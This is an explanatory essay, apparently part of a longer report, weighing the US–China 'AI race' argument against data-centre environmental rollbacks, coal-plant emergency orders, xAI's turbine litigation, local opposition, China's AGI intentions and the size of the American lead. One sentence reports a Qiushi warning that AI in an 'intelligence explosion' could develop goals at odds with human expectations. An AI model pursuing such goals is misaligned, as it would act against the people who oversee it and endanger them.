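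He also told agencies to presume that federal funding does not trigger NEPA if it covers less than half of a project's cost. Federal loans of $499 million to a $1 billion data centre would therefore not normally trigger a review. The order covers any data centre project with at least $500 million in committed investment or more than 100 megawatts of new demand, and any of four cabinet secretaries can add others. Wildlife agencies are to assess common kinds of construction once for the next ten years instead of repeating the work at every site. The government will also offer federal land for the projects, including parts of military bases.

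Trump's stated reason for the order relaxing environmental review of data centres was to "vault the United States further into the lead" in important technologies. If the country is already ahead, supporters have to argue that a bigger lead is worth the extra environmental damage, which is harder than arguing that the country must avoid losing. The order also revoked one that Biden had signed six months earlier. Biden's order, too, had offered federal land for data centres, but it expected developers to supply clean power.

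An executive order cannot repeal a law, so its effect depends on the rules agencies write afterwards and on whether courts uphold them. Trump told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to change its Clean Air Act rules and other rules, and the EPA has begun doing so.

### Building before the air permit arrives

A company must get a permit, through a process called New Source Review, before building a large new source of air pollution. The current rule forbids permanent work on a polluting unit, including foundations, building supports and underground pipework, until the company has the permit, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* (2026). In May 2026 Lee Zeldin, the head of the EPA, proposed to let developers start on parts that emit nothing, such as cement pads, wiring and piping, while they wait for the permit. The EPA had previewed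 the idea in guidance in September 2025, according to Perkins Coie's *Accelerating AI Infrastructure* (2026).

In its announcement, EPA (2026) argued that the old definition slowed work that posed no danger to health or the environment. Zeldin also said the change would "advance the next great technological forefront", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA Plan*. His statement is a fairly mild version of the race argument.

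According to Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026), the requirements for equipment that does pollute would stay the same. The proposal is therefore one of the milder changes, and it could save a developer months of groundwork. Its main risk is weakening the permit in practice. Regulators use the review to decide what pollution controls a plant needs and whether the local air can take more pollution. They may find it hard to refuse a permit to a company that has already spent tens of millions of dollars on the site. In June, environmental and public health groups formally responded to the proposal with the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Joint Comments of Environmental and Public Health Groups* (2026).

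### Coal plants past their retirement date

The Energy Department has used Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to stop coal, oil and gas plants from closing. The section lets the energy secretary order a plant to generate electricity in an emergency. Congress passed it in 1935 after wartime power shortages, and the government used it sparingly for almost a century, according to Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Since May 2025 the department has issued more than 40 orders and extensions under it to delay retirements. The coal plants affected are in Washington state, Indiana, Michigan and Colorado, according to Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026), and in Florida, according to CBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping west Michigan coal plant open* (2026).

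Much of the litigation has centred on J.H. Campbell, a 64-year-old coal plant in Michigan that its owner, Consumers Energy, had planned to close in May 2025. Just before the plant was due to close, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered it to stay available. His department argued that the threat of blackouts and data centres' need for more power amounted to an emergency, according to Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency'*. Wright's order overrode a closure that Michigan's regulators and the regional grid operator had approved after long reviews. It therefore prevented the improvement in air quality that the closure would have brought, although it did not lift a pollution limit.

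On 11 September 2026 a federal appeals court unanimously struck down the first Campbell order. The judges found no emergency in the legal sense and warned that the department's broad reading of the word would "threaten the stability of the energy market" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). The department's own regulations define an emergency as an unexpected shortage of electricity. Demand from data centres that will take years to build fits that definition poorly, because utilities can foresee it and plan for it.

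Wright issued a seventh Campbell order in November anyway, while the department asked the full court to rehear the case, according to CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open*. This time the department cited a report on the previous winter's extreme cold. The order runs until 12 February 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (2026). Goldberg (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order* that the court refused on 4 December to reconsider its ruling. The decision could help opponents of the other orders, which rest on similar legal reasoning, but it leaves Trump's 2025 declaration of an energy emergency in force.

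### xAI's turbines near Memphis

Elon Musk's company xAI has built data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, faster than the local grid could supply them, and has used gas turbines to provide the rest of the power. At the first site, Colossus 1, it ran as many as 35 turbines that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said had no permits. It later removed 20 and got permits for the other 15, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

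For its next data centre, Colossus 2, xAI put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator wrote that it understood the turbines to be "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer. The state required no permit. The NAACP sued in April 2026. By then the site had at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts, according to the complaint as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026).

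The Justice Department joined the NAACP's pollution lawsuit against xAI in June and asked the judge to dismiss it. The department claimed that the federal government alone could end such a lawsuit, and it called xAI's turbines a national security matter because the Pentagon and other agencies rely on AI tools. It said such suits could threaten "technological growth, American energy independence and national security". Engadget's *Judge says xAI must face NAACP lawsuit on data center pollution* reports that the department described xAI's operations as a crucial part of American military operations.

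Judge Debra Brown rejected the government's request on 19 October, because nothing in the Clean Air Act lets the government dismiss a citizen's lawsuit on its own authority. On 30 October she rejected xAI's argument that the turbines were mobile sources and so exempt from permits. She has not decided whether the company broke the law.

The judges in both the Campbell and the xAI cases ruled on what the law allowed, so they did not have to decide how much pollution a lead over China justifies. If the administration believes the lead justifies more pollution than the law allows, it can ask Congress for an exemption, and the representatives of the people who live near the turbines could then vote on it.

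### Pollution, water and bills

Estimates of the Southaven turbines' pollution differ by a factor of three. The complaint, as summarised by the court, put their potential emissions at about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year. International Business Times UK reports higher figures from the NAACP, including more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides. The company has added turbines since the lawsuit began, which probably explains most of the difference. All these figures are the plaintiffs' estimates of what the turbines could emit, and actual emissions may well be lower.

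Those figures don't include carbon dioxide. Gas turbines of this kind emit very roughly half a tonne of it per megawatt-hour, so 495 megawatts running all year would produce about 2 million tonnes.

Campbell, which has almost three times that capacity, emitted about 1,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 2,000 tons of sulphur dioxide between the first order and the end of June 2026, according to Grist. The Environmental Defense Fund, one of the groups that sued, estimates that the plant's pollution could contribute to about 100 new cases of asthma among the 3,000 people who live nearby.

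Water use varies too much between sites for a single figure to be very helpful. Evaporative cooling takes a lot of water. Closed systems use much less but often need more electricity, so they can reduce demand on the local water supply while adding to the load on the grid.

Campbell's extra cost is better documented. Consumers Energy put it at $259 million up to the end of June, after subtracting $239 million earned from selling the electricity. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reports that it had passed $300 million by November. The company wants to recover the money from customers in Michigan and ten other states. If ten million households paid all of it, each would owe only about $30 in total for a year and a half. But according to Inside Climate News, the closure was part of the company's plan to save its customers $600 million through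 2040.

The same outlet reports that electricity rates rose 5 per cent nationwide in 2025. New data centres probably caused some of the increase, but fuel prices and spending on power lines also affect rates. In places where many data centres have opened, the rise could be much larger than the national average.

### Whether environmental rules are the bottleneck

A rule that takes a year to comply with may delay a project by less than a year, or not at all. Suppose a developer has to wait five years for a turbine and one year for an air permit. It can apply for the permit while it waits for the turbine, so abolishing the permit would save no time. The permit's effect on the chance of losing the race, which is *d* in the inequality from the first section, would therefore be zero.

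The example is fairly realistic. The wait for some large gas turbines is now more than five years, according to an Oak Ridge report cited by The Vanguard USA. The Clean Air Act gives regulators one year to decide on a complete application for a major new source of air pollution, and a 2023 amendment to NEPA limits even the longest environmental reviews to two years. Agencies sometimes miss or extend these deadlines, and lawsuits can add more time. Many data centres never need a NEPA review, because a company that builds on private land with its own money may need no federal decision. Developers also wait for transformers, chips and grid connections, which an environmental waiver does not provide.

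Southaven is a good counterexample. According to the complaint, the first turbines were installed between August and mid-December 2025, a period of less than five months. xAI already had turbines it could bring in on trailers, so a one-year permit process would probably have been its longest wait. Permits can delay a company in that position, especially if it wants power before it has a proper grid connection. But delaying xAI would not necessarily delay the United States, which has several other companies building frontier models.

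The case for faster permitting is strongest for transmission lines. A long line may need permission from several states and federal agencies, and its opponents can sue over each decision. Without the line, a new wind farm or nuclear plant may have no way to deliver its power, so a slow review can keep an old coal plant open. Supporters can also point out that China builds power plants and transmission much faster than the United States does, and that much of its new capacity is wind and solar. Capelouto reported that Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, recommended to Congress a response to China that included help for data centre construction.

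China's speed also comes partly from state-owned grid companies and from residents having less power to object. The United States could not copy these conditions simply by shortening its reviews, but it could hire more permit staff and enforce deadlines without weakening the standards projects must meet. Trump's permitting order would help transmission, nuclear and geothermal power as well as coal and gas.

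The administration's treatment of wind power is hard to reconcile with its claim that a shortage of electricity threatens the country's lead in AI. Grist reported that by mid-August 2026 the administration had committed about $4 billion to paying companies to stop offshore wind projects that could have powered more than 15 million homes. By Food & Water Watch's conversion, that is about as much electricity as four of the largest proposed data centres would use in a year. The administration may prefer gas because data centres need steady power and wind is intermittent, but that does not explain why it would pay companies to stop wind projects.

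### The local opposition of 2026

Local opposition may now delay more projects than federal environmental review does. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) cites a Heatmap poll in which registered voters were evenly divided in August 2025 about having a data centre near them. By May 2026, 71 per cent were opposed and 21 per cent in favour. Gallup also found 71 per cent opposed to construction in their communities. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) cites a University of Pennsylvania survey in early August that put opposition lower, at 61 per cent, up 12 points in about half a year.

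Walker reports that officials of both parties have increasingly backed moratoriums. Food & Water Watch, which is campaigning for a national pause under the proposed AI Data Center Moratorium Act, says New York has enacted a one-year pause on new data centres. The group also claims that communities defeated more than $130 billion of projects in the first seven months of 2026. House Republicans have cited an estimate that opponents delayed or obstructed about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone. Both sides have reason to prefer a high number, which campaigners can present as success and Republicans as damage.

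In Utah, the investor Kevin O'Leary planned a data centre called Stratos on a site roughly twice the size of Manhattan. According to KERA News' *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), a local council approved it in May 2026, but opposition grew, and O'Leary agreed to cut the project to a quarter of its original size after the president of the state senate raised concerns. Residents have also sued, claiming that the county did not consult them properly. Shortcuts in federal review do little to settle disputes like this one and may make them worse, because people who have lost the chance to object in a federal review can still object at a council meeting.

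### The claim that China is behind it

O'Leary blamed China for the opposition to Stratos, claiming that "hundreds of millions of dollars" of Chinese money lay behind such protests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kevin O'Leary claims Chinese propaganda is to blame for anti-datacenter backlash*. Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, said that some of the opposition came from "foreign-sourced dark money". The head of the American Edge Project, the Meta-funded advocacy group, wrote that Beijing "cannot out-build us, so it is trying to talk us into handcuffing ourselves". These claims go further than the usual race argument, in which opponents of a project help China unintentionally.

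There is some evidence of Chinese activity. In June 2026 OpenAI said it had banned a group of probably Chinese accounts that had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centres while posing as Americans. It thought a private company working for provincial governments in China had run them. In August the social network X reported that about 200 accounts from a suspected Chinese bot farm had posted about AI and energy, out of 200,000 suspected accounts it had identified. Masley adds that a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party funds fringe American groups, which have helped to block data centres in one or two places. This may be the strongest evidence for the claim, because those projects did not go ahead.

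None of it comes close to explaining a national change in opinion. The accounts that OpenAI found were active during the winter, when opposition was rising quickly, but their posts attracted little attention. Ben Nimmo, who leads the company's investigations, said that the debate "existed already" and that he saw no sign the operation had succeeded. OpenAI needs data centres and would benefit from discrediting their opponents, which makes its finding more believable. (X belongs to Musk, who has a similar interest, and its report did not show that the posts had changed anyone's mind.)

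Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that his team had not "found much". He could not rule out secret payments to influencers, but he thought China had no need to make them, since real people were already angry. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, believes the Chinese interference is real but warned that it is not why data centres are unpopular. Science and Technology Daily's *U.S. Public Opposes Data Center Construction, Is China to Blame Again?* (2026) attributes the opposition to rising electricity prices. The newspaper is run by the Chinese state and is not neutral, but American opponents also complain about rising electricity prices.

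O'Leary's specific accusations look weak. He claimed that Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit, was working for the Chinese government, which the group denies. NPR found that the group's tax records show revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, similar to other years in the past decade. O'Leary's own team could point only to tens of thousands of dollars of possibly foreign money, according to Washington Post reporting relayed by The Insider, a Russian news site.

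The claim has still gained support in Congress. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on foreign influence, and Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate. Another Republican called for legal action against nonprofits he accused of having Chinese backing, according to Semafor's *China has a growing role in US tech discourse*. Such action could weaken environmental limits even if the rules stay the same, because nonprofits brought the lawsuits over Campbell and the Southaven turbines.

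## Whether China is running the same race

The first premise of the race argument is that China and the United States are pursuing the same goal. This is close to true if the goal is an economy that runs on AI or an army equipped with it, because Chinese leaders have announced both aims. But the most alarming versions of the argument depend on the Chinese government trying to reach AGI first, and specialists on China disagree about whether it is.

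### Plans and speeches

China's fullest statement of its aims is the AI+ Initiative, a set of instructions that the State Council (2025) sent to ministries and provinces in August 2025. The council wants AI throughout science, industry, consumption, public services and government. It aims for adoption of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. These targets are probably easier to meet than they sound, since the smart devices include AI-equipped phones, cars and household appliances.

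The instructions cover crop breeding, elder care and bidding for public contracts, but AGI and superintelligence do not appear. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked "what can this technology do for my economic, political and social goals". *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that officials want AI they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy. The State Council did ask for breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which companies need to train the largest models. But such clusters would also help to run AI services for a billion people, so the request does little to show whether China is pursuing AGI.

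In the 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026, the government promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This mention of AGI takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, according to *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Still, Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) says that no consequential national policy document had mentioned AGI before. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, notes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that the government left AGI out of its work report for the year. She concludes that Beijing sees AGI as a worthwhile long-term pursuit for researchers but has not staked the country's future on it.

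The rest of the plan is more combative. In the same forum, Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan, and noted military metaphors such as "storm heavily fortified positions". He found striking similarities to the American AI Action Plan, since both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and want to speed up its development and spread. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the Five-Year Plan also prioritises "intelligentised" warfare.

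Xi Jinping has used competitive language about AI for years. The Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, has held two study sessions on AI. At the first, in October 2018, Xi called AI a "strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global technology competition, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). At the second, in April 2025, he spoke of what China must do to "win superiority in the field of AI", according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He asked for advances in basic theory and for Chinese-made chips and software, but also wanted AI work to be "strongly oriented toward applications" and warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Both records are summaries by the state news agency, so outsiders know only what the Party chose to publish.

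The specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* drew different conclusions from the summary of the 2025 session. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought China believed it could win through adoption rather than by reaching AGI. Helen Toner of Georgetown University noticed that the summary did not mention AGI, or even large language models, and that the invited expert came from an older branch of the field. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society wrote that it was "game on for AI supremacy" for Xi and the Politburo, and thought Chinese leaders probably saw falling behind on AI as an existential threat.

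These readings conflict less than they seem to, because a government can compete hard in AI without believing that AGI is the goal. Loke and Toner have the better textual evidence about what AGI means to Beijing. But the Party publishes so little of its internal debate that its silence about AGI is fairly weak evidence of what its leaders think.

Some Chinese officials have since become more outspoken. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, described AI as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). In November *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with people's expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language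 on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. So at least some people in the Party take superintelligence seriously, although the *Qiushi* article is better evidence that they fear it than that they want to build it.

### Chinese companies and AGI

Several Chinese companies say openly that they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, is one of the best-known advocates. According to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*, DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department to become a "driving force" in AGI, and its rival Zhipu planned to spend the proceeds of a stock market listing on the same goal. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap that runs past AGI to superintelligence.

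Some Chinese developers also want AI that improves itself, which is how people usually expect superintelligence to arrive. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese developers as trying to catch up with Anthropic in this area. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Alibaba's roadmap is an obvious exception to this.

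Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that there may be "one or two" Chinese companies with an American attitude to AGI. That seems low, given how many have announced the aim, though announcing it is easy and helps to attract investors and staff. Companies also disagree about what AGI would be. Transformer notes that several prominent Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. A laboratory that believes this may invest in robots instead of ever larger language models.

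Comparing Chinese AI companies with American ones is fairer than comparing the Chinese government with American companies, as people who say that China is not racing often do. The American government has no AGI programme either, and some of Trump's advisers regard imminent AGI as a distraction. If the United States is racing because OpenAI and Anthropic are, then DeepSeek and Alibaba should count for China. The largest difference between the two countries' companies is money.

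### Money and chips

Graylin put American spending on AI at more than $1 trillion a year, at least 12 times the $50 billion to $80 billion he gave for China. He gave no breakdown, so the figures are only a rough guide. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion Zhipu had raised in total with the $13 billion Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) compares an $8.2 billion Chinese state fund for AI start-ups, and tens of billions from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, with the $100 billion to $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project.

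These comparisons are not like for like, and a dollar buys more engineering in China, but adjusting for these differences would not close a gap this large. Beijing's targets also suggest that it expects most of the gains from AI to come in other industries. RAND reports that by 2030 Beijing wants an AI industry worth $100 billion that creates more than $1 trillion of value elsewhere in the economy.

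China may be spending less because it has different goals or because it cannot buy enough chips, whose sale to China the United States has restricted since 2022. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks the shortage matters a good deal. She told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, Chinese laboratories would be unwise to bet everything on scale, and that spreading AI through industry suits a country with many factories and plenty of industrial data. Kyle Chan writes in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and physical uses of AI because of both "industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus". Neither says how much each cause contributes, which seems very hard to measure.

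Some historical evidence suggests that China focuses on applying AI by choice rather than because it lacks chips. Sheehan says the AI+ Initiative closely matches how the Party imagined AI six years ago, before the chip controls. Xi was already asking for AI in medicine, education and elder care in a 2018 speech, so the chip shortage that began in 2022 cannot have caused that preference. But few governments were thinking about AGI in 2018, so the preference does not tell us what Beijing would do today if it had as many chips as it wanted.

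That situation may be getting closer. According to Graylin, a Chinese food delivery company recently trained a very large model on 50,000 Huawei chips, and the model was only a few months behind the best publicly available American ones. If Chinese companies can do this routinely, the chip shortage will explain less of what they choose to build.

### Not racing, or racing with fewer chips

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They saw no sign of a Manhattan-type project and said that most of the government's influential advisers doubted AGI was imminent. In their view, the AGI race is between American companies, which use China to justify it. They wrote before the Five-Year Plan and the statements of 2026, and said only that China was not "presently" racing. Transformer's writer agrees with them but has worked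 with Ó hÉigeartaigh on the same question, so this is not independent confirmation.

A government that badly wanted AGI but lacked chips would also spend less than its rival, praise efficiency, and perhaps push companies to sell applications to fund their research. Low spending is therefore weak evidence that a country is not racing.

How China distributes its scarce chips is more informative. It has scattered many of them among small data centres, which local governments built to meet targets, often without regard for demand, according to Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China in DigiChina's 2026 forum. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably give most of its chips to one or two laboratories. The Five-Year Plan aims to reduce the waste with a national network that sends work to underused machines. That looks more like a public utility than a crash programme, although pooling computing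 power would also make it easier to concentrate later.

Secrecy would be another sign that China is racing. Anyone who expected AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage would be unlikely to let companies give away their best models, yet DeepSeek and others publish theirs for anyone to download. Graylin says officials at first rebuked DeepSeek for releasing such a good model, then encouraged it when they saw how well the world had received the model. The case that China was racing would become much stronger if Beijing began to forbid such releases, move leading researchers into work they could not publish, or put newly available chips into a few enormous training runs while businesses went short.

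By these tests the Chinese state is not in the AGI race that Leopold Aschenbrenner described, though several Chinese companies are, with much less money. The state could join within months, because it controls large banks and can direct chips to a laboratory. Triolo sees the Five-Year Plan as sharper and more driven by security than the last one, so he would presumably be less surprised by this than Ó hÉigeartaigh.

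A lack of interest in AGI also does not mean that China would slow down. Mint's report describes officials and engineers who accept that AI may be dangerous but do not intend to hold back while they are behind. This supports the race argument's fifth premise, that the rival will not restrain itself, rather than its first.

The first premise does hold for David Sacks's version of the race, in which the winner is the country whose technology the world uses, because China also wants to spread its AI at home and abroad. But losing that race would mean lost sales and influence, not permanent subjection to a rival with superintelligence, so an advocate who relies on this version must accept a smaller *L*, the harm from losing. The same safeguard would then have to cause a longer delay to justify dropping it.

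### How talk of a race can start one

China's aims also depend partly on what it thinks America's aims are. Chinese government reports on AI often cite American national-security think tanks, according to a paper from CNAS (2019), so people in Beijing are reading American arguments for racing. Triolo says Chinese leaders increasingly believe that the United States wants AGI so that it can gain and use a decisive advantage over China. A few influential Americans have argued for something like that. A Chinese official could easily mistake their essays for government policy, much as Americans may mistake a Chinese company's ambitions for Xi's.

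*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* gives unusually detailed evidence of how Chinese strategists see the United States. It examines every article from 1988 to 2022 in China's largest academic database with the Chinese words for both "intelligent" and "military" in its title, 140 in all. Their authors were mainly military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. Ninety of the articles mention the United States, which comes up more often than all other countries combined.

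Chinese defence writers took little interest in AI until 2015, just after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy. Many of them understood the strategy as a plan to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, and the White House published two papers on AI strategy. China's State Council followed in July 2017 with its own national plan, which some foreign analysts thought strikingly similar to the American papers. That plan set off American fears of losing an AI race, so each country could point to the other's strategy as the reason for its own.

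One of the Chinese authors, Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defence University, wrote of military AI that "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up". An American advocate of racing could have written the same sentence. A few authors were more cautious, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that adopting AI hastily could bring the army "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". But nearly all the articles urged China to move quickly, in order to catch up with the United States rather than overtake it.

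The study shows that Chinese strategists used American plans as a reason for China to spend more. It is weaker evidence that gentler American language would have made a difference. AlphaGo's technical success would have alarmed the Chinese army even if nobody in Washington had mentioned a race. Chinese defence engineers, like American contractors, also have an interest in describing a foreign threat. People who write articles about military AI are likely to favor it anyway, and none of these articles is an official statement. China may also no longer aim merely to catch up. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that many researchers noticed a new confidence in the 2026 Five-Year Plan.

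Talk of a race can also weaken the people who argue for restraint, which was the complaint in Shanghai about the White House's AI Action Plan. Transformer describes a similar case in Washington, where conservatives accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials" when he appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI rules. In both cases, advocates of safeguards had to defend themselves against the charge of helping the other side, though neither case shows that a policy changed.

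Chinese state media made that charge during the American slowdown debate of September 2026. Dario Amodei had proposed that democracies slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed, and had asked for tighter chip controls to protect that lead. In the state-run Global Times, Qi quoted experts who said that Amodei and his opponents in Washington both wanted to contain China. One of them, Ma Jihua, said of AI companies much what Americans who oppose a slowdown say about China, that none of them would really hold back and each only wanted its rivals to.

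Another Global Times article, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The newspaper publishes what the Party is happy for foreigners to read, so neither article shows what Chinese officials privately think of a slowdown. The articles do show how easily an opponent of restraint in Beijing could dismiss Amodei's proposal, since he had combined it with measures against China. He did so because he thought the United States could not safely slow down without a lead, but from Beijing the measures that protect the lead look like the purpose of the proposal.

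It is also unclear how large a lead would be enough. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington and none of them had a clear answer. She argues that Americans keep seeing China as about to catch up because they mistake its ambitions for achievements and a few examples for the whole country. If she is right, a larger lead would not make Americans much more willing to accept safeguards, because they would still fear that China was about to catch up.

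Rhetoric is only part of the cause. The chip controls probably did more than any speech to convince Xi that China needed its own chips, and would have done so even if American officials had never used the word "race". The rhetoric also hasn't made cooperation impossible, since Trump said after meeting Xi in November 2026 that they had agreed on "joint guardrails".

Kerry McInerney, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) that racial ideas help explain why the story of an AI race is so persuasive. McInerney says the story presents China and America as opposed civilisations, which makes cooperation seem unrealistic from the start, and that it revives in technological form the "Yellow Peril", an old European and American fear that China would overrun or control the West.

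This kind of fear doesn't require racial prejudice, since Americans talked about the Soviet Union in similar terms. People can also worry about the Chinese government's power for good reasons, as many people of Chinese descent do. But McInerney's argument may explain why the evidence about China's aims has had so little effect on the American debate. Someone who already thinks of China as a single hostile mind will assume that DeepSeek's ambitions are the Party's and that a plan for AI in elder care is a cover for something else.

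## How long a lead lasts and what it would give the leader

Even if China wanted exactly what the United States wants, the race argument would still need its second premise, that a lead gained now will last and matter, and its fourth, that losing would be worse than the extra risk from removing safeguards. Most estimates put the American lead at roughly half a year. Whether that is long enough to justify giving up a safeguard depends on how quickly rivals can copy the leader and what the leader could do in the meantime.

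### Measuring the gap

Researchers measure a lead in months by taking the best Chinese model's score and finding how long ago an American model first reached it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, and Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives three to six.

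Researchers also compare closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, matched what the best closed models had scored six to seven months earlier. This evidence partly overlaps with comparisons of American and Chinese models, because Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models and American companies make the best closed ones.

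Percentage estimates of the gap between US and Chinese models can vary widely. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put the gap at 3 per cent in autumn 2026, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. It compared DeepSeek's score of 81.1 on the LiveBench test with 83.4 for Anthropic's model. But in late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the best Chinese model scored 47 on another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, against 65 for Anthropic's best, a gap of 28 per cent.

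Some of the difference comes from newer models and a recent change to the second index, but the difficulty of the test also matters. Half a year of progress may add only a point or two when the best models are all near the top of a test, but could add 20 on a harder one. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which Abiri cites as evidence that leads disappear quickly, reported that the gap on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024. At least part of the gap probably closed because American models had little room left to improve. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) similarly warn against judging models from different years on one fixed set of tests, because each test suits the models of its own era.

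Abiri also cites Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The American lead there shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. This result is harder to dismiss because the test has no maximum score, although voters may not notice differences that would matter in difficult work.

Measuring the lead in months mostly avoids the ceiling problem but has two weaknesses. If progress speeds up, the same seven-month lead will mean a larger difference in ability. Epoch also dates models by their public release. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead.

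Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). People can therefore use the same model to argue that China has nearly caught up or that it hasn't, depending on which month's ranking they cite.

None of these measures includes the number of copies of a model that a country can run. That number depends on computing power, where the American advantage is much larger, between 9 and 16 times depending on what one counts.

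### How capability reaches rivals

American companies have so much more computing power than Chinese ones that they ought to be further ahead. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the leading Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, IFP calculates that this should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months.

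The measured lead is about half that. IFP attributes most of the difference to *distillation*, which means training one model on the output of another. It estimates that distillation gains Chinese companies about six and a half months, which is two doublings, or the equivalent of having four times as many chips.

To distil a model, a developer sends it a very large number of questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. This saves the developer much of the cost of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem repeatedly and learns from its successes. American companies now use more than half their computing power for such methods, according to Hindustan Times. After DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Anthropic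 reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

ChinaTalk acknowledges that the evidence for the figure of six and a half months is thin. Chinese companies may also be using each chip more efficiently, which would explain part of the difference. ChinaTalk doubts this, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and should find efficient methods sooner.

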